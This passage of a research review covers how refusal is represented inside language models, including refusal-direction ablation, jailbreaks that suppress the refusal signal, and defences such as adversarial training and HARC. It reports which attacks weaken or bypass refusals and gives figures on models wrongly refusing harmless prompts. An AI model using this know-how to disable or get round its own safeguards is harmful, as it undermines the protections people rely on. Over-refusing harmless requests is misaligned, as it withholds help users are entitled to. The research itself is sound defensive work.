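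Even for harmful requests alone, more than one direction can control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) started from a random vector and repeatedly adjusted it until it controlled refusal with little effect on ordinary replies. Directions found this way induced refusal more effectively than the difference in means. They also produced more refusals of harmful requests at any given rate of refusing harmless ones. These results confirmed the 2024 team's suspicion that a cleaner direction existed.

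Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for cones of directions. A two-dimensional cone contains every mixture of two perpendicular directions in which neither has a negative weight, such as three parts of one to one part of the other. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Directions from the higher-dimensional cones worked less reliably, especially in smaller models.

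A cone does not prove that a model has several separate mechanisms, because later layers can mix directions that start at right angles. Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing one direction could weaken another in later layers. They set a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that erasing either direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. They trained directions to meet this standard as closely as possible and found several that still affected refusal, although the effect declined as they searched for more.

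This kind of search can find vectors that control refusal even if the model doesn't rely on them in ordinary conversations. The six heads raised the same problem. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed it by showing that a suitable input text can change the strength of one of their independent directions. They also note that they trained all the directions on the same target replies, which may have hidden other mechanisms.

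The refusal direction is therefore "single" only in the sense that one direction is enough to control most refusals of harmful requests in the models tested. Other directions can do so too, and refusals for other reasons depend partly on something else.

### Training a model to rely on the direction less

If a model's refusals depend heavily on one direction, an attack can succeed by weakening the signal along that direction. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* that four very different jailbreak methods all shifted activations away from the refusal direction. When the researchers restored the signal to its usual level for harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working.

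Yu and colleagues presented their defence at ICLR in 2025. It trains a model to refuse harmful requests while the signal along the refusal direction is removed for part of the training, so the model has to learn to recognise harm in other ways. The training also includes harmless requests with helpful answers, to keep the model useful. The direction shifts as the model changes, so they recomputed it every four training steps. The finished model runs with nothing removed.

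The first three columns of results show the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful reply under attack, before and after this training. The last column shows the percentage of harmless but risky-looking prompts that the model answered.

| Model | Computer-searched text | Requests reworded by another model | Jailbreaks written by people | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
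| Llama 3 8B | 27.1 → 13.3 | 29.9 → 11.5 | 7.1 → 5.5 | 97.2 → 97.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.5 → 16.6 | 69.7 → 21.8 | 72.9 → 6.5 | 92.4 → 88.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 61.4 → 11.6 | 38.4 → 8.8 | 26.2 → 9.9 | 89.2 → 88.7 |

Ordinary refusal training on the same data did much less. It left Llama 3 8B slightly more vulnerable to the computer-searched text, at 28.3%. Mistral answered fewer of the harmless prompts after the new training, but the drop was exactly the same after ordinary refusal training. Scores on a standard test of knowledge changed by less than one point in all three models.

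The method also takes little extra compute. Training on simulated attacks usually means repeatedly searching for new attacks, while this method needs only about 50% more forward passes (runs of the model on an input) than ordinary fine-tuning. Two methods that take more compute protected Llama 3 8B better against the attack text found by computer search, but worse against reworded requests.

Erasing the refusal direction also became much less effective after this training. Refusal in the 13 models that the 2024 team studied therefore depended on this direction partly because of how developers had trained them, and different training can reduce that dependence.

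The defence still failed sometimes, often when an attack made the model reply in another language, such as Italian, or in very casual English. Yu and colleagues had computed the direction using harmless instructions in a quite different style, and they recommend using more varied ones. The original finding has a similar limit. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, notes that the 2024 team first demonstrated it in English.

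## Does the signal mean "this is harmful" or "refuse"?

Arditi and Obeso drew a bigger conclusion from the pie experiment than that six heads can trigger refusal. In *Refusal mechanisms*, they suggested that Llama-2-7b-chat represents a task separately from whether the task is harmful. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Patching the signal at the bracket from a harmful prompt makes the model refuse a harmless request.
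2. The refusal still mentions the pie.
3. The patched signal is therefore separate from the model's representation of the task.
4. The model therefore computes a harmfulness feature and refuses when that feature is active.

Arditi and Obeso hypothesized from this that refusal happens in three steps. First, the early layers form a representation of the task. Next, the early-middle layers compute a harmfulness feature from that representation. The middle and late layers then use both to write the reply, which is a refusal if the harmfulness feature is active.

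The third premise is plausible, but the pie replies support it less than they seem to. Patching the bracket doesn't change the activations at the word "pie", and the model can still copy information from there to later tokens. It could therefore keep talking about pies even if the patched activation contained information about bombs. The steering experiment is better evidence, because the refusal direction is an average over sixteen harmful objects, which removes most of what is specific to any one of them. Arditi and Obeso also wrote that the model might represent the two things "orthogonally" (at right angles), but they did not report measuring the angle.

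The fourth premise doesn't follow from the other three. If the signal at the bracket meant only "refuse", the model would still have access to the word "pie", so it would decline to explain how to make a pie, as it did in the experiment.

The reasons the model gave for refusing don't show which of the two the signal means either. Meta had trained Llama 2 on refusals that came with lectures about harm, so once the model starts to refuse, it will probably mention harm whatever caused the refusal. A commenter on the 2023 post compared these reasons to the explanations people invent after the fact. Arditi agreed in a later discussion that models often give coherent reasons for refusing that have little to do with the real cause.

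One reply slightly favours the harmfulness interpretation. With the six heads at their normal strength, the model agreed to help with a pie but warned against putting drugs in it. A weak harmfulness signal explains this more naturally than a weak refusal signal, but a single reply is weak evidence.

If the signal tracks harm, developers could monitor it to catch dangerous requests that the model is about to answer. A signal that tracks only refusal would be low in those cases, so it wouldn't flag them.

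### Harm at the end of the instruction, refusal at the end of the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether models including Llama 2 represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A model that behaves as intended refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, so nobody can tell a harmfulness signal from a refusal signal. The researchers therefore collected harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, none of which used a jailbreak.

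They looked at the activations at two positions: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing marker. At each position, the correctly refused harmful instructions formed one cluster and the correctly accepted harmless ones formed another. Zhao and colleagues then checked which cluster the mistakes were closer to:

| Mistake | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
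|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction that the model accepted | Harmful, refused | Harmless, accepted |
| Harmless instruction that the model refused | Harmless, accepted | Harmful, refused |

At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, but by the end of the prompt they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues pointed out another possible explanation, which is that a model that accepts a harmful instruction may have wrongly judged it harmless by the end of the prompt. In that case, the last token would still represent harm, but incorrectly. To rule this out, they had to change the signals and see what happened.

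They computed a harmfulness direction as a difference in means at the last instruction token, and a refusal direction at the last prompt token. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Yet adding either one made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests. This is a problem for the argument from the pie, because a signal can cause a refusal whether it represents harmfulness or refusal.

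### Asking the model about harm

To separate the two directions, Zhao and colleagues designed what they call a reply inversion task. They described a request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, rather than asking the model to carry it out. The model had to answer "Certainly" for harmful requests and "No" for harmless ones. This reverses the pattern of an ordinary conversation, where the model agrees to harmless requests and refuses harmful ones.

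Zhao and colleagues illustrated the results with a cake and a bomb:

| Request | Answer without steering | Answer after steering with the harmfulness direction | Answer after adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The request to make a bomb is the more revealing case, because adding the refusal direction made the model deny that the request could cause harm. If that direction had meant "this is harmful", adding it should have made the model more likely to answer "Certainly".

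The cake result is weaker evidence than it looks, because "No" is both the correct answer for a cake and the kind of word that a refusal direction might promote. The direction could have changed the model's judgement and still produced "No". A reader of the forum post about the study also objected that answering "No" is not refusing, since a real refusal would decline to answer. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that they had counted "No" as a refusal in this task. They suggested that the direction may work in a shallow way, by promoting words with a refusing meaning, and expected mixed results if the prompt did not ask for one of two words. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would make a cleaner test.

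The harmfulness result is weaker in some models than in others. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the steering on two newer models. Adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers and, at first, 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. In a stricter version that compared it with random directions of the same size, it reversed none of Llama's answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe".

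Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness signal to build a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies an instruction by the cluster its activation falls into. On persuasion prompts, which argue the model into answering a harmful request, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time using Qwen2's activations. Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to flag unsafe prompts, scored 17.8%. This was one of Latent Guard's strongest results, and the gap was smaller across all the jailbreak types. Every persuasion prompt was harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%, but Latent Guard was also good at recognising harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. The harmfulness signal also stayed largely the same after training that made a model accept harmful instructions.

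### Which signal do the six heads carry?

The bracket at position 17 comes after the instruction, so on Zhao and colleagues' account it should carry refusal more than harmfulness. They checked every token in Llama 2's closing marker, including this bracket, and the three tokens before the marker. Only the last instruction token fitted the harmfulness pattern in all their models, which doesn't rule out a harmfulness signal at the bracket in Llama 2 alone. They also averaged over the middle layers, while the six heads are in layers 5 to 10 of 32.

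The depth of the heads suggests instead that the signal means "this is harmful". *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model and found that harmful and harmless requests were easiest to tell apart at layer 9. The change in the residual stream that accompanied refusal came mostly later, growing from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, and was nearly at right angles to the harm direction throughout. If Llama 2 works similarly, the six heads act at about the stage where the model detects harm, before it has written most of the refusal signal. Chu and colleagues' harmful detection heads lie at a similar depth.

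The two signals may not be clearly distinct at that depth. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The directions were most alike around layer 12 and diverged in layers 20 to 28. If the same is true of Llama 2, the signal from the six heads could be a mixture of "harmful" and "refuse" that later layers separate.

No one seems to have run the reply inversion task on the six heads, so this interpretation is inferred from other experiments. Researchers could add the heads' averaged direction and ask Llama 2 whether a request to make a pie could cause harm, preferably with neutral answer words. If the model said yes, that would support Arditi and Obeso's harmfulness feature. If it refused to explain how to make a pie but still classed the request as harmless, the signal would be closer to a bare "refuse". Arditi and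 Obeso showed that the signal can make the model refuse, so "refusal direction" describes their results, but "harmfulness feature" remains a reasonable guess until someone runs this test.

### What produces the refusal signal

In the second step of the 2023 hypothesis, the model computes harmfulness from the task, but the hypothesis doesn't specify how. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) looked for the earlier features that contribute to the refusal direction. The project began as a two-week research sprint at MATS and used Google's small Gemma-2-2b-it model.

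Arditi and Obeso measured the strength of the signal along the refusal direction at layer 15, at the last prompt token. They then calculated the signal's gradient with respect to the activations at layer 5, which shows how much the signal would change if any one number in those activations rose slightly.

The gradient is a list of numbers that is hard to interpret, so Arditi and Obeso compared it with the features found by a sparse autoencoder. Each feature has its own direction, which is also a list of numbers. They scored each feature by multiplying the matching numbers in its direction and the gradient, then adding the results. For example, if the gradient were (3, −1), a feature with direction (1, 0) would score 3, so strengthening it should push the model towards refusal. A feature with direction (0, 1) would score −1, so strengthening it should push the model away from refusal.

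Lee, Breck and Arditi added up each feature's scores over all the prompt tokens and picked the features with the highest totals. They then strengthened these features one at a time in prompts that the model normally answers. They changed activations only on the prompt, not on the reply, so that they would alter how the model interpreted the request without directly altering what it wrote.

| Request | Some of the highest-scoring features | Reply after strengthening one of them |
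|---|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination | Refused to generate sexually explicit content |
| How to run a lab experiment on a new bacterium | Death, infectious disease, apocalypse | Refused because of a "potentially dangerous pathogen" |
| How to get a client to pay for a service | Scam, hiding, fake | Refused to explain how to scam people |

For the hugging prompt, the features with the most negative scores were about social gestures, farewells and greetings, topics that make a hug seem innocent. Randomly chosen features had less effect on the refusal signal than the highest-scoring ones.

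These results suggest that the model first detects particular dangers, and that each of them can then strengthen the refusal signal. It does not seem to start from one general harmfulness feature. A commenter on the 2023 post had already guessed that refusal would come from adding up several features, such as sex, drugs and harmfulness.

Adding the refusal direction itself had a different effect. On the payment prompt, the model refused to explain how to get the client to pay, but also wrote that charging for a service is "a legitimate business practice". This looks like a refusal without a judgement that the request is harmful, as Zhao and colleagues' account would predict. But the model also warned about manipulation and fraud in the same reply, and its stated reasons are weak evidence of whether it judged the request harmful. Arditi noted that when the team strengthened the features instead,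 the model's stated reasons did match them.

The main weakness is that the team wrote only three prompts, which Arditi described as "very cherry-picked". They chose requests close to the border between refusal and compliance, where a small change can alter the outcome, and Arditi thought that even there the results depended on the exact wording. They picked layer 5 for no particular reason. They also suspected that the method would work badly on requests the model already refuses, because the refusal signal may be too strong for small changes to make much difference. The method therefore can't yet explain why a model refuses to help with a bomb, the case they started with.

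Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar pattern in a much more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then the company's lightweight commercial model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how the model's features influence one another. In its case study of refusal, features for specific kinds of harm fed into a general feature for harmful requests. The researchers found evidence that the model learned the specific features in its first stage of training and that fine-tuning combined them into the general one. Arditi had reported a similar preliminary result in 2024, that models already have some harmfulness feature before chat training and that safety training connects refusal to it.

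If a general harmfulness feature causes refusal, it should account for much of the difference between requests that a model refuses and those it answers. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3-7B by patching directions between matched requests. A single harmfulness direction reproduced about 33% of the full patch's effect on refusal. Sixteen directions related to morality in general reproduced only 24%, although they reproduced 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgements. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend more on harm than on morality in general. But most of the effect on refusal came from outside the harmfulness direction, and with only 42 pairs of requests, the gap between the effects on refusal and on moral judgements was not statistically clear.

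The result was different in Llama-3.1-8B, where the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and the harmfulness direction reproduced 59%. The three-step hypothesis may therefore fit some models better than others, and neither this model nor the previous one is the Llama 2 model it was meant to explain.

### Training the two signals to act together

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Chua and colleagues found that one type of jailbreak had this effect in Llama-3.1-8B, leaving the harmfulness signal high but the refusal signal low. A second type left the refusal signal high but the harmfulness signal low, and a third kept both low. With the first two types, both signals became strong once the model was writing its harmful reply, but by then it was too late for the model to refuse.

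Their method, HARC, fine-tunes a model so that both signals become active on harmful requests and neither does on harmless ones. For each harmful prompt, the training applies this penalty:

penalty = max(0, m − harmfulness signal) + max(0, m − refusal signal)

Each signal is the cosine similarity between the activation and the relevant direction, and m is the level each signal should reach. If m is 0.3 and a prompt has a harmfulness signal of 0.4 and a refusal signal of 0.1 (all invented numbers), the penalty is 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. Training can reduce this penalty only by strengthening the refusal signal. A similar penalty covers the first 32 tokens of the reply, in case the model detects the harm only after it starts writing. The training also includes ordinary examples of refusals and a term that keeps replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

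The comparison with ordinary refusal training is useful because both methods used the same data:

| Model | Training | Harmful replies under attack | Risky-looking harmless prompts refused | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 67.0 |
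| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 63.2% | 9.1% | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary refusal training | 25.7% | 33.9% | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 71.7 |

Ordinary refusal training made both models safer but more likely to refuse harmless requests. HARC made them even safer and reduced these mistaken refusals. On a second test of mistaken refusals, Llama's rate rose from 7.4% to 8.1%, while Qwen's fell by more than half.

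These results fit the idea that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals that training can link. They don't prove that one causes the other, because the penalty only rewards the model for having both. After training, the two directions were more alike in the layers HARC targeted, so it would be harder to tell whether a signal there means "harmful" or "refuse".

HARC helped least against attacks that hide a request inside computer code, where harmful replies fell only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34% in Qwen. The original models showed little of either signal on these prompts, so the training had almost nothing to strengthen. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed to defeat HARC. They found that someone able to retrain the model could undo the protection.
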